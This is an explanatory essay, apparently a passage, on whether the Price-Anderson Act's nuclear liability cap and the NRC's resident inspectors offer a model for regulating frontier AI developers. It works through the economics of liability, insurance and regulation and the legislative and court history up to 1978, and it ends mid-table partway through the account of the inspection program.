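# Capped nuclear liability and resident inspectors as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

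## What a liability cap and an on-site inspector each do

One proposal for overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would legally cap their liability for a catastrophe and, in return, station government inspectors on site. The supposed precedent is American nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act capped reactor operators' liability in 1957, and federal inspectors began working on site at the plants about twenty years later.

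A liability cap limits what a company pays after an accident, and an on-site inspector influences how it operates beforehand. Knowing how uncapped liability affects a company's behavior helps explain why anyone would trade one for the other.

### How the prospect of paying damages induces care

In the United States, someone injured by a company can sue it under tort law, which is mostly state law made by judges. The usual standard is negligence, under which the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. This duty already covers AI developers, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), although courts have decided few if any cases about general-purpose models. Some activities fall under strict liability instead, which requires payment for harm even without proof of carelessness. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat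 It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of dynamite blasting, where debris can land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is, and argues that courts should put advanced AI in the same class. Courts may decline, since judges are generally reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will buy any safety measure that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid as a result. Society would want it to use the same test.

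The reasoning fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He called parties judgment-proof if they couldn't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they would lose $30,000 either way. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

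Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. It can halve that chance by spending $20 million a year. This would reduce the expected harm to society from $100 million a year to $50 million, which is well worth the expense. But the firm can never lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $10 million a year to $5 million. It therefore doesn't spend the money.

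That calculation assumes strict liability. Negligence gives a somewhat stronger incentive, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $20 million measure as reasonable care, adopting it eliminates the firm's entire expected loss of $10 million instead of half of it. This firm would still decline, but a firm worth a little over $20 billion would adopt the measure. Under strict liability, only a firm worth more than $40 billion would. But for negligence to work this way, the court has to know what reasonable care consists of.

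### What a cap changes

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages that victims can collect for one accident. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* describes how a capped firm pays either the harm or the cap, whichever is smaller. Insolvency already limits payment in the same way, to the value of the firm's assets. A $60 billion cap on its own therefore does not change the behavior of a firm worth $10 billion.

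Compulsory insurance up to the cap can give a firm a financial reason to adopt a safety measure. If the insurer charges the expected payout, ignoring overheads, $60 billion of cover costs $60 million a year without the measure (0.1% of $60 billion) and $30 million with it. The measure therefore saves the firm $30 million a year in premiums and costs $20 million, so the firm buys it. With a $5 billion cap, the premium drops only from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the firm again declines the measure. The break-even cap is $40 billion.

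| Arrangement | Yearly value of the $20 million measure to the firm |
|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $5 million |
| $60 billion cap, no insurance | $5 million |
| $60 billion cap, compulsory insurance priced to risk | $30 million |
| $60 billion cap, compulsory insurance at a flat price | nothing |
| $5 billion cap, insurance priced to risk | $2.5 million |

In the flat-price row, the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has adopted the measure, so the premium is the same either way and a fully insured firm gains nothing by adopting it. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care when insurers can observe care, and to no care when they cannot. The second outcome is worse than having no insurance, since an uninsured firm at least has its own assets at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*,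 reached the same conclusion about care two decades later. Insurers can observe some kinds of care more easily than others. They can check cheaply that a utility has installed a safety device, but they may have little idea how well it trains its operators.

Economists call this loss of care under insurance moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists deductibles, monitoring, conditions on coverage and outright refusal to insure as ways insurers can counter it. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. So even the version of the cap that works in theory needs someone to inspect the firm, whether for the insurer or the government.

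A $10 billion firm simplifies the arithmetic, but the largest developers are worth far more. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a New York Times report of a valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned share offering. A firm with $2 trillion to lose would count the full $100 billion of harm, so without a cap the measure would be worth $50 million to it. A $60 billion cap would cut that to $30 million. The cap would therefore weaken the rich firm's incentive to take care, although the same cap, backed by insurance, strengthens a small firm's. Valuations overstate what victims could collect, because the shares might collapse after an accident, and some of the harms people fear from AI exceed $2 trillion. Even so, predicting a cap's effect on care requires comparing the cap with what the developer could pay.

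The cap also leaves $40 billion of the harm uncompensated in the $60 billion case. Victims may have to bear this themselves, or the government may give an indemnity, which is a promise to pay what another party owes or, here, would have owed without the cap. An indemnity compensates victims but does not improve safety, since the firm still does not pay. Either way, the firm's activity is subsidized, because even with the safety measure in place, others carry $20 million a year of expected harm (0.05% of $40 billion). The subsidy might be defensible if AI development brings large benefits to people who never pay the developer for them, a possibility van der Merwe and colleagues raise when they warn that liability could suppress useful innovation.

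A liability cap is quite different from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, though people sometimes discuss them together. A cap limits total liability but leaves the right to sue intact. Because tort law is mostly state law, a federal statute could preempt certain claims entirely. If it put no federal claim in their place, it would affect the firm's incentives in the same way as a cap at zero.

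### When to regulate instead

The alternative to making firms pay for harm is to tell them beforehand what precautions to take and check that they take them. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares the two approaches on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the firm, and how much each approach costs to administer.

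Liability often has an advantage over regulation because it leaves decisions to the party that understands the activity. No regulator knows whether the tree in someone's backyard will hit the neighbor's garage. Regulators can have the advantage where assessing a risk takes specialist epidemiology or ecology. Frontier AI developers probably know more than regulators do, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect a significant gap in information and technical competence between the developers and any regulator.

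The case for regulation is stronger when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, as the worked example shows, and when it is unlikely to be sued. Some harms are hard to trace, emerge years later, or are spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Someone whose bank login was stolen by a criminal using an AI model may never learn that AI was involved. If victims of the $100 billion accident had only a 50% chance of suing successfully, the safety measure would be worth $2.5 million to the uninsured firm instead of $5 million.

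Administrative cost favors liability again. Courts have work to do only when harm occurs, while inspectors draw salaries in every year without an accident.

For an AI catastrophe, then, two of the four grounds favor liability and two favor regulation. Shavell does not settle such cases by counting grounds. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), shows how the two methods combine. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *h* the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue. Society wants to minimize *x + p(x)h*. The firm minimizes *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The regulator knows the range of harms across the industry but not the *h* of any one firm, so it has to set a single standard, which is too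 strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

Regulation and liability together usually work better than either alone. The regulator sets a moderate minimum, and fear of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. In Shavell's numerical illustration, parties could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard under regulation alone requires each of them to spend $86.12 on care. When liability is added, with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard drops to $70, because most parties now choose to spend more than that. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, the best standard returns to $86.12, because liability is too weak to add anything.

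### The case for the pair, and where it is weak

In this model, a low liability cap makes every firm judgment-proof by statute, just as low assets would, so something other than liability has to induce the missing care. In the worked example with a $5 billion cap, the safety measure costs $20 million but is worth only $2.5 million to the firm, which will not buy it. An inspector with legal authority can require it. Because the measure is worth $50 million to society, inspection is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $30 million a year. Where the possible harm far exceeds what the firm could pay, liability is a weak deterrent even without a cap, so capping it sacrifices little.

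This argument shows that an inspector can make up for a cap, but not that a cap is desirable. In Shavell's model, wherever liability still has some force, keeping it alongside regulation gives better results than regulation alone, so the reason for limiting liability has to come from outside the model. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and discourages firms from activity that would benefit society. A government that sets safety standards in advance can then let compliance reduce a firm's liability or, in some situations, replace it. Unlike a plain cap, this relief depends on the firm's compliance. But van der Merwe and colleagues worry about conditional protection too, because a company that is safe from lawsuits once it meets the standard has little reason to do better, and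 AI safety practice is still too immature to lock in.

An inspector stationed inside the company can learn more than a regulator who only asks for documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that many risks depend on how developers use and supervise their own models internally, and that testing a model from outside reveals little about this. Someone on site can question staff, examine live systems and follow up unexpected findings. The paper is about independent evaluators who enter by agreement, but these reasons also apply to officials. Liability is another reason to have an inspector, because under a negligence rule a company may avoid investigating its own risks for fear that the record will help a plaintiff. An inspector can insist that it investigate. In Shavell's terms, the inspector lets the regulator learn an individual firm's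 *h* and adjust the standard to it. On-site inspection does take up staff time and expose trade secrets.

The pairing is weakest, however, when the inspector can see what a company does but doesn't know what it should do. Shavell observes that safety regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to devise it. If the inspector required a different $20 million measure that left the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the money would be wasted, and under the $5 billion cap the firm would have almost no financial reason to point out the mistake. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that reviewers without the expertise to recognize a problem can do more harm than no review. He credits the nuclear industry's self-regulation to experts supplied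 by the companies, and doubts that AI firms would give up theirs.

Inspection also does not solve the other half of Shavell's problem, which is that a utility may build a plant it should never have built. A firm that obeys every rule still does not pay for the expected harm of operating at all. Only a power to refuse permission would address this.

### What a precedent would have to show

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the nuclear liability and insurance regime a "successful precedent" for AI. For the nuclear case to support a trade of capped liability for resident inspectors, Congress must at least have linked the two measures, either by granting or keeping the cap because inspection would replace the lost incentive, or by requiring inspectors in return for the cap. The measures were introduced about twenty years apart and may be unrelated.

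The liability cap and the inspectors would also have to have worked, and the rarity of accidents is weak evidence that they did. A plant with a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster has a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without one. At half that risk, the chance is 98.5%. Changes in operators' behavior that can be traced to their premiums or to the on-site inspectors would be better evidence.

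Finally, the conditions that made the arrangement work for nuclear power would have to recur in AI. Insurers would have to be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one, inspectors would have to know what to require, and the cap would have to stand in a similar relation to what the company could pay. Some differences are already clear. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* urges the nuclear model on AI companies but concedes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms. A reactor is also harder to hide than a file of model weights.

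## 1954–1978: Congress caps nuclear liability and the Supreme Court upholds it

The first American companies to work with nuclear materials built and ran plants for the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Insurers would not cover the work, so the government often agreed to pay for any loss or claim arising from it. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) traces federal nuclear indemnities back to these contracts. Brown wrote for a group of energy contractors with a stake in keeping such protection, so his history is more reliable on bills and dates than on the merits of the law.

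Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over this work, and the AEC continued to indemnify its contractors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly and allowed private companies to own and run reactors under an AEC license. The AEC did not indemnify these companies, and they had to promise to hold the government harmless for damage caused by their nuclear material.

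### Why companies would not build

Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on. They offered at most $60 million of liability cover per plant, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978). In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of how bad a reactor accident could be. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, from a reactor one-sixth to one-eighth the size of those in use by 1978. The available insurance would have covered less than 1% of the property damage.

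WASH-740 described what a worst-case reactor accident near a major city could do. People in the industry thought such an accident very unlikely, but nobody could estimate the probability. The first indemnity bill dates from March 1956, before the study came out, so the study could not have started the push for legislation.

The companies that supplied reactors were as worried as the utilities that would run them. Charles Weaver, a vice president of Westinghouse, told Congress in 1956 that the indemnities in his company's naval reactor contracts depended on the government having funds available, didn't apply to liabilities arising after the work was finished, and didn't cover Westinghouse's own suppliers. A General Electric vice president also asked for the new law to cover government facilities.

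Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms would predict the opposite of this reluctance, since the utility in his example builds too readily. But General Electric and Westinghouse had large businesses outside nuclear power, and they could have lost those too after one reactor accident. For such a company, a small chance of ruin may outweigh the profit from a few reactors. Shavell also assumes that owners care only about their average loss, but managers and shareholders may fear bankruptcy more than that average suggests.

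Liability was probably not the only obstacle to private nuclear power. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, an encyclopedia article, notes that private electric companies still considered nuclear plants too expensive after Congress capped their liability. By 1964, only thirteen plants were operating, and they sold less than 1% of the country's electricity. Wider investment came after Congress authorized research help for proposed plants, waived charges for leasing fuel and contributed to construction costs. Industry spokesmen maintained for twenty years that private nuclear power could not survive without the cap, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

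### Indemnity and cap as separate proposals

The early bills treated the indemnity and the cap separately. On March 1, 1956, Representative Melvin Price of Illinois introduced a bill that would have let the AEC indemnify the owners, operators, designers and builders of a licensed reactor against uninsured claims. The bill did not cap their liability. Six days later, Representative Cole proposed an alternative that limited a licensee's total liability to twice the original cost of the plant.

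Cole's formula would have tied the cap to the plant's cost. The McGuire station in North Carolina, later the subject of the Supreme Court case, reportedly cost about $1 billion for its two reactors. Under the formula, its cap would have been about $2 billion, more than three times the cap in force when the case was decided. Cole dropped the idea in May 1956 and instead introduced an AEC-drafted bill to indemnify licensees.

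Clinton Anderson, a senator from New Mexico, chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both houses. His bill of May 25, 1956 set the indemnity at $500 million, the figure later enacted, and covered the AEC's contractors as well as its licensees. The committee approved a revised version in June, but neither house debated it before Congress adjourned. Price and Anderson tried again in January 1957. The House passed their legislation in July and the Senate in August, with little controversy, and it became law on September 2.

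### How the 1957 scheme paid for an accident

The finished statute, *Public Law 85-256* (U.S. Congress 1957), first required the operator to show that it could pay for some of the damage itself. The operator of a power reactor with an electrical capacity of 100,000 kilowatts or more had to obtain as much cover as private sources would provide, then $60 million. The AEC could accept less for smaller plants. Most operators would meet the requirement with insurance, but the Act also allowed self-insurance and private contractual guarantees.

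The AEC had to sign an agreement with each operator to indemnify it for up to $500 million per accident beyond what private insurance covered. The costs of investigating claims and defending lawsuits came out of that sum, leaving less to compensate victims.

The Act also capped total liability for one accident at $500 million plus the private insurance that the AEC required, which made $560 million for a large plant. If claims seemed likely to exceed the cap, the AEC or anyone it indemnified could ask a federal court to take control of the money. The court could halt payments, divide the fund among claimants and set some aside for injuries that had not yet appeared. Victims could not recover damages above the cap from anyone. Under the Act's statement of purpose, federal funds would cover only "a portion of the damages".

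Suppliers got the same protection as operators because the law defined the "person indemnified" as both the company that signed the agreement and "any other person who may be liable". *Atomic Energy*, a note in the Michigan Law Review on the new law, describes this reach as part of the basic design. If a faulty valve caused an accident, victims could still sue the valve maker, but the money would come from the fund attached to the reactor. Paying from one fund, whoever is liable, is a form of channeling. It spared suppliers from buying separate cover for every plant they sold to and addressed Weaver's complaint about subcontractors.

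The Act covered "any legal liability" from a nuclear accident, apart from listed exceptions such as acts of war and workers' compensation claims by employees at the site. The list did not include recklessness, so a company that caused an accident through reckless conduct was still protected.

### What was left to make operators careful

An operator with full private cover therefore paid nothing from its own assets for damage outside its site. Its insurers paid first, then the government, and victims bore any loss above the cap. This protected operators far more than a cap alone would have.

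Insurers could still charge careless operators more for the first $60 million of coverage, but the government's indemnity fee depended much less on care. The standard fee was $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat capacity, so the annual fee for a reactor producing a million kilowatts of heat was $30,000. The AEC could reduce the fee for some classes of license based on a plant's type, size and location, but an operator could not lower the standard rate by training its staff better. In effect, this was flat-price insurance, which leads operators to take no care in Shavell's model.

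Whether the fee was also a subsidy depends on how often accidents happen. A 1975 government study estimated the chance of a reactor's fuel overheating and melting at about one in 20,000 per year. If every meltdown used up the whole $500 million, the expected payout would be $25,000 a year, slightly less than the $30,000 fee. At ten times that accident rate, taxpayers would be giving the operator cover worth $250,000 a year for the same fee.

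The owner's largest potential loss was probably the plant. The Act excluded damage to property at the reactor site, so the owner had to bear that loss or insure it separately. At a plant like McGuire, worth about $1 billion, the owner stood to lose nearly twice what all the victims could collect. But if an accident destroyed a $1 billion plant and $7 billion of other people's property, an owner considering only its own losses would take into account one-eighth of the total if it had no property insurance, and less if it did.

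### The oversight clauses and whether they were the price

Three sections at the end of the 1957 Act deal with safety instead of money. One created a statutory Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, with up to fifteen members appointed by the AEC for four-year terms. The committee had to advise on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on the adequacy of safety standards. Another section required the committee to review and report on every application to license a power or testing reactor, and the AEC had to publish each report except where secrecy rules prevented it. The last required the AEC to hold a hearing on each such application after thirty days' notice.

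These clauses let outsiders find out what the AEC's own experts thought of a reactor before the AEC licensed it. The Act did not oblige the AEC to follow the experts' advice. The clauses also did not provide for day-to-day monitoring of how a plant was run, which resident inspectors later did under a different agency.

The cap and the safety clauses became law together, and Congress may have accepted one in exchange for the other. The titles of the committee's hearings, which Brown cites, offer some support for this reading. The 1956 hearings were titled *Government Indemnity for Private Licensees and AEC Contractors Against Reactor Hazards*, and the 1957 hearings were titled *Government Indemnity and Reactor Safety*. The committee had limited the second round to matters that the first had missed or covered poorly, so by then its members evidently thought that safety belonged in the discussion.

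The statute's text, however, suggests that Congress did not regard public reports and hearings as what operators gave in return for the liability cap. Neither the indemnity nor the cap depends on a favorable safety report, and the hearing requirement applies whether or not anyone asks for protection from liability. The indemnity covered only licenses issued before August 1, 1967, while the safety clauses had no end date. If Congress had intended an exchange, one would expect both parts to lapse together. The statute's stated purpose was to protect the public and encourage the industry, and it mentions compensation and limited liability as the means, but not safety review.

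Some members of Congress may still have been more willing to vote for the cap because the safety clauses came with it. That political package would be weaker than the exchange needed for a precedent. The statute contains no argument that public review would restore the care lost by capping liability. Brown's account of the 1956 and 1957 hearings doesn't report one either, though it concentrates on contractors.

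### The AEC as promoter, licensor and indemnitor

The strength of the new oversight also depended on the AEC, which had reasons to want reactors built. The AEC had helped to write the 1957 Act, which was meant to encourage the industry. In the 1960s it subsidized research, fuel and construction for the companies whose reactors it licensed. At the Joint Committee's safety hearings in 1973 and 1974, AEC officials testified that nuclear reactors were safer than any other way of generating power.

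This made safety decisions awkward for the agency, because refusing a license or demanding an expensive change would protect the public but slow the program the AEC was supposed to advance. The advisory committee only partly solved this problem, because the AEC chose its members. Publishing the committee's reports was probably the more useful safeguard, since the AEC would have to overrule its advisers in public.

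The indemnity might have made the AEC more cautious, and its licensing powers were comparable to those of an insurer that monitors its customers. But its motive for caution was weaker than a private insurer's. The Act let the AEC sign indemnity agreements before Congress had appropriated money for them, so a large payout would presumably have come from the Treasury rather than the agency's regular budget.

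Congress separated the roles in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and the indemnity agreements with licensed plants. The Energy Research and Development Administration, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over the agreements with government contractors. The regulator became more independent of the industry, but the cap on what operators could owe did not change.

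### 1966: victims no longer have to prove fault

The 1957 Act guaranteed a fund, but state tort law determined when a victim was entitled to money from it, and that law varied by state. Some states might not apply strict liability to a reactor accident. Others set deadlines for suing that could expire before a radiation injury became apparent. Valid claims might spend years in court while the money went unused.

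There was considerable resistance to replacing state law altogether with a federal law of nuclear accidents. In 1966, Congress instead required operators and the other companies covered by the scheme to agree in advance to waive certain defenses if an accident qualified as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They could not argue that they had taken reasonable care, that the victim was partly to blame or had accepted the risk, or that an unforeseeable event had intervened. They also could not rely on short filing deadlines. A victim then had to prove only the injury and that the accident had caused it.

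State law still governed the claim, but the waiver removed most of the obstacles. The waiver applied only if the AEC, and later the NRC, decided that an accident met the criteria for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Victims of other accidents had to rely on ordinary state law.

The concession cost operators less than it might seem, because insurers and the government would pay most of the additional claims, up to the same limit as before. The waiver mainly helped victims, who could now collect more quickly and reliably, though not necessarily in full. Trading easier recovery for limited recovery came closer to a bargain than anything in the 1957 Act, but it covered only compensation and came nine years after the cap.

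### 1975: operators begin to insure one another

In 1965 Congress extended the scheme for ten years, to 1977, and provided that the government's share would shrink as private insurance rose above $60 million. By 1974 private insurers were offering nearly $110 million per plant, but the total available to victims was still $560 million because each additional dollar of private insurance reduced the government's share by a dollar.

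Meanwhile the possible damage from an accident had grown. Reactors were several times larger than the one studied in WASH-740, and consumer prices had risen by more than half since 1957. Critics in Congress pointed out that utilities had built three dozen new plants since the limit was set and planned two hundred more. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called nuclear power "technological suicide" at the Joint Committee's hearings. Defenders replied that the government had never paid a claim for an accident at a licensed plant, and that many scientists thought a serious accident would never happen.

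The 1974 renewal bill came closer than the 1957 Act to tying the cap to evidence about safety. The AEC had commissioned a study of reactor risk led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A White House memo, *Enrolled Bill H. R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974), explained to President Ford that the bill would not take effect until the Joint Committee had reported to Congress on its review of the study. Congress could then block the extension with a resolution the president could not veto. If Rasmussen had found reactors dangerous, operators might have lost their protection for new plants. Ford vetoed the bill on October 12, 1974, because he considered this arrangement unconstitutional, although he accepted the other provisions.

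Congress passed a similar bill without the condition, and it became law on December 31, 1975. By then the NRC had published the Rasmussen study. The new statute, *Public Law 94-197* (U.S. Congress 1975), extended the scheme to August 1987 and included the phrase "phaseout of governmental indemnity" in its title. A White House (1975) memo on the bill described a gradual transfer of the indemnity from the government to private sources.

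The replacement was a retrospective premium, an insurance payment that operators owe only after an accident. If damage at any plant exceeded the plant's private insurance, the operator of every licensed commercial reactor would have to contribute. The NRC set the amount at $5 million per reactor. The government would pay only after this pool was exhausted, and by 1978 its share had dropped to $85 million.

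| Who would pay for a $7 billion accident | 1957 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance and, from 1975, the operators' pool | $60 million | $475 million |
| Government indemnity | $500 million | $85 million |
| Total available to victims | $560 million | $560 million |
| Left unpaid unless Congress acted | $6.44 billion | $6.44 billion |

Every new reactor added $5 million to the pool and reduced the government's share by the same amount. Seventeen more reactors would therefore end the government's indemnity, even if private insurance did not increase. After that, the cap would rise as the pool grew, because the law now set the limit at $560 million or the total cover required of operators, whichever was greater.

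The pool moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry, but it also changed each operator's incentives, because most of the premium savings from making a reactor safer went to other operators. Suppose there are 60 reactors with different owners, each with a one in 20,000 yearly chance of an accident large enough that every owner must pay the full premium. Each owner would pay about $15,000 a year on average, only $250 of it because of the risk from its own reactor. Halving that risk would save the owner $125 a year in expected premiums and save the other 59 owners $7,375 between them.

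An operator thus gained almost nothing from the pool by making its own plant safer, but it had a financial incentive to want all the other plants to be safe. In principle this could lead operators to watch one another, and they would know more about running a reactor than most government officials. But at $5 million per reactor, the incentive was small. On these assumptions, eliminating all risk at the other 59 plants would have been worth only $14,750 a year to each owner, which would hardly pay for one inspector. A much larger premium, or a higher estimate of the risk, would make mutual supervision more worthwhile.

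The 1975 amendments also stated that Congress would "thoroughly review" any accident whose damage exceeded the liability cap and take whatever action it considered necessary to protect the public. Legislators had recognized in 1957 that they could vote more money after a disaster, but the original Act had not committed them to considering it.

### The trial judge strikes down the cap

When Congress made that promise, a lawsuit in a North Carolina federal court was already challenging the cap. Duke Power was building the McGuire station on Lake Norman, about seventeen miles from Charlotte, and the Catawba station on another lake nearby. About 1.5 million people lived within fifty miles of each plant. A group of residents had failed to stop the AEC from issuing a construction permit for McGuire. They and others then sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional, but did not ask for damages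 or an order to halt construction.

The case went to Judge James McMillan, who heard four days of evidence in 1976 and toured McGuire, then under construction. His opinion, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (McMillan 1977), expresses admiration for Duke's engineers. But he was also struck by the heat that radioactive decay keeps producing after a reactor is shut down. At McGuire this amounted to about 80,000 kilowatts per reactor, enough to melt through the steel vessel within hours if the cooling failed. No one had tested the complete emergency cooling system in a reactor of that size.

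Before ruling on the cap, McMillan had to decide whether the residents could sue. A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means, roughly, an actual injury that the challenged law helped to cause and that a ruling could remedy. There had been no accident, so nobody had lost any compensation. McMillan relied partly on the effects of ordinary operation, including small releases of radiation and lake water heated to 95 degrees Fahrenheit or more in hot weather. To connect these injuries to the Price-Anderson Act, he quoted the industry's testimony to Congress that it would not have built nuclear plants without the liability limit. If that was true, there would be no McGuire station without the Act, and so none of these injuries.

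The companies' opponents now attacked the cap in court using the same testimony the companies had used to win it. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) predicted that McMillan's decision would delight opponents of nuclear power, who believed the industry depended on the Act.

On March 31, 1977, McMillan ruled that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. He found no rational relation between $560 million and the damage that a major accident was likely to cause. He also found that the Act took away the right to sue for anything above that sum without giving full compensation in return. In his view, the cap also treated people unequally, because the whole country could benefit from nuclear electricity but people living near the plant would bear the uncompensated cost of an accident. He considered it irrational to place that cost on only a few citizens,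 according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling (1977).

This last objection resembles the economic complaint that a cap subsidizes the company. In a severe accident the neighbors would have provided that subsidy, and McMillan argued that Congress had no good reason to make them do so.

### The Supreme Court restores it

The Supreme Court reversed McMillan in June 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It agreed that the residents had standing but held that the cap was constitutional. Three justices concurred but expressed doubt that the case belonged in federal court. Environmental Law Reporter also expressed unease, describing the majority's reasoning as a roundabout route to a question it wanted to settle.

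The residents argued that a statute of such public importance called for strict scrutiny, but Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, treated it as an ordinary economic regulation. Courts presume that such laws are constitutional and ask only whether Congress had some rational basis for them. The parties apparently agreed that encouraging nuclear power was a legitimate aim and that limiting liability was a means of pursuing it, so the remaining dispute was over the $560 million figure.

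Burger accepted that the fund might prove too small. Nobody could know what an accident would cost, so he thought any figure Congress chose would be partly arbitrary. He found it sufficient that Congress had chosen this one with some care and had later promised to act if it proved inadequate. A rational-basis test does not require Congress to choose a good figure, so the ruling is weak evidence that $560 million was a sensible limit.

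The Court did not decide whether the Constitution entitled victims to anything in return for losing the right to sue above the cap. Even if they were entitled to something, Burger wrote, the Act's help in securing and speeding up payment was a reasonably just substitute, and due process required no more. Under the Act, victims of a major accident would not have to prove fault, and some could claim up to twenty years later. One court would divide the fund, so people who sued first could not empty it. Most of the money would still be available if the operator went bankrupt.

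A right to sue for $7 billion was worth only as much as the companies could pay before going bankrupt. If Duke Power could have paid only $400 million, victims would have been better off with the $560 million guaranteed under the cap. If Duke and its suppliers could together have paid $2 billion, the cap would have cost victims more than $1.4 billion, although they would not have had to prove fault.

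The Court dismissed the equal-protection objection more quickly. The residents had not pressed it on appeal, and the majority held that the rational basis it had already found for the law was enough.

The two courts differed most clearly over Congress's promise to act. McMillan quoted the promise in full, then described $560 million as the most that all the victims together could recover. He concluded that the residents had no adequate assurance of compensation. Burger treated the same promise as one reason the limit was acceptable.

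McMillan's reading is closer to what a victim could have enforced. The clause committed Congress to review the accident and do whatever it thought necessary, but specified no amount or deadline. A later Congress could have decided that little was necessary, and a victim could not have sued over that decision. Environmental Law Reporter found a real intention in the legislative history to provide some compensation, though the extent of the compensation and the strength of the commitment were unclear. Burger could give the promise weight because he asked only whether Congress had acted rationally, and a legislature that expects to revisit a figure has less need to get it right the first time.

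The promise also did not specify who would pay. If Congress raised the additional money from reactor operators after a disaster, they would face some liability above the cap and might take more care beforehand. Using general tax revenue would give them no such incentive.

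## 1974 to today: inspectors move into the plants

While McGuire's neighbors were fighting the liability cap in court, critics complained that the NRC's inspectors made too few inspections, spent too little time at the plants, and read paperwork there instead of watching people work.

### Inspection by visit

The inspectors traveled from five regional offices, in or near Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and San Francisco, according to the NRC's *Revised inspection program for nuclear power plants*. An operating reactor typically had about two visits a month, each lasting two or three days. According to Ernst Volgenau's *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), the average inspector spent 493 hours a year at plants, about a quarter of total working hours. Volgenau ran the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement, and his paper became the basis for the resident program.

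Inspectors spent only about a fifth of their on-site time watching people run, test or repair reactors, and the rest reading documents, according to the *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980). That fifth was about one-twentieth of their total working hours.

The NRC worked this way because its staff believed that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant" and that it had to come from sound design, qualified people and good management. The operator was responsible for safety and checked its own work through a quality assurance program. Inspectors mostly checked that the program existed and that the records showed people following it. But an inspector who relies on records will miss a skipped test if someone has recorded it as done. Volgenau acknowledged that the NRC was placing considerable confidence in what operators wrote down.

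NRC officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that plant managers could generally predict the dates of even unannounced visits. Inspectors could also take half an hour to get through the gate, which gave the staff some warning, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979).

### From two inspectors to a national program

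In June 1974 the AEC began a trial in which it moved two inspectors close to the four sites they covered. The trial ran until October 1976, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The inspectors spent more time on site and got to know the plants better. Operators also seemed to pay more attention to the rules when they dealt with an inspector more often.

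The NRC's evaluation found no clear evidence that either inspector had lost objectivity, but with only two people it could hardly have ruled out the danger. Even if one inspector in five would eventually side with the plant, there is a 64% chance that neither of the two would.

Volgenau then compared the existing system with four alternatives, projecting what each would require in fiscal year 1981.

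| Arrangement | Staff | Yearly cost | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from regional offices | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 |
| Inspectors based near clusters of plants | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at every reactor site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 |
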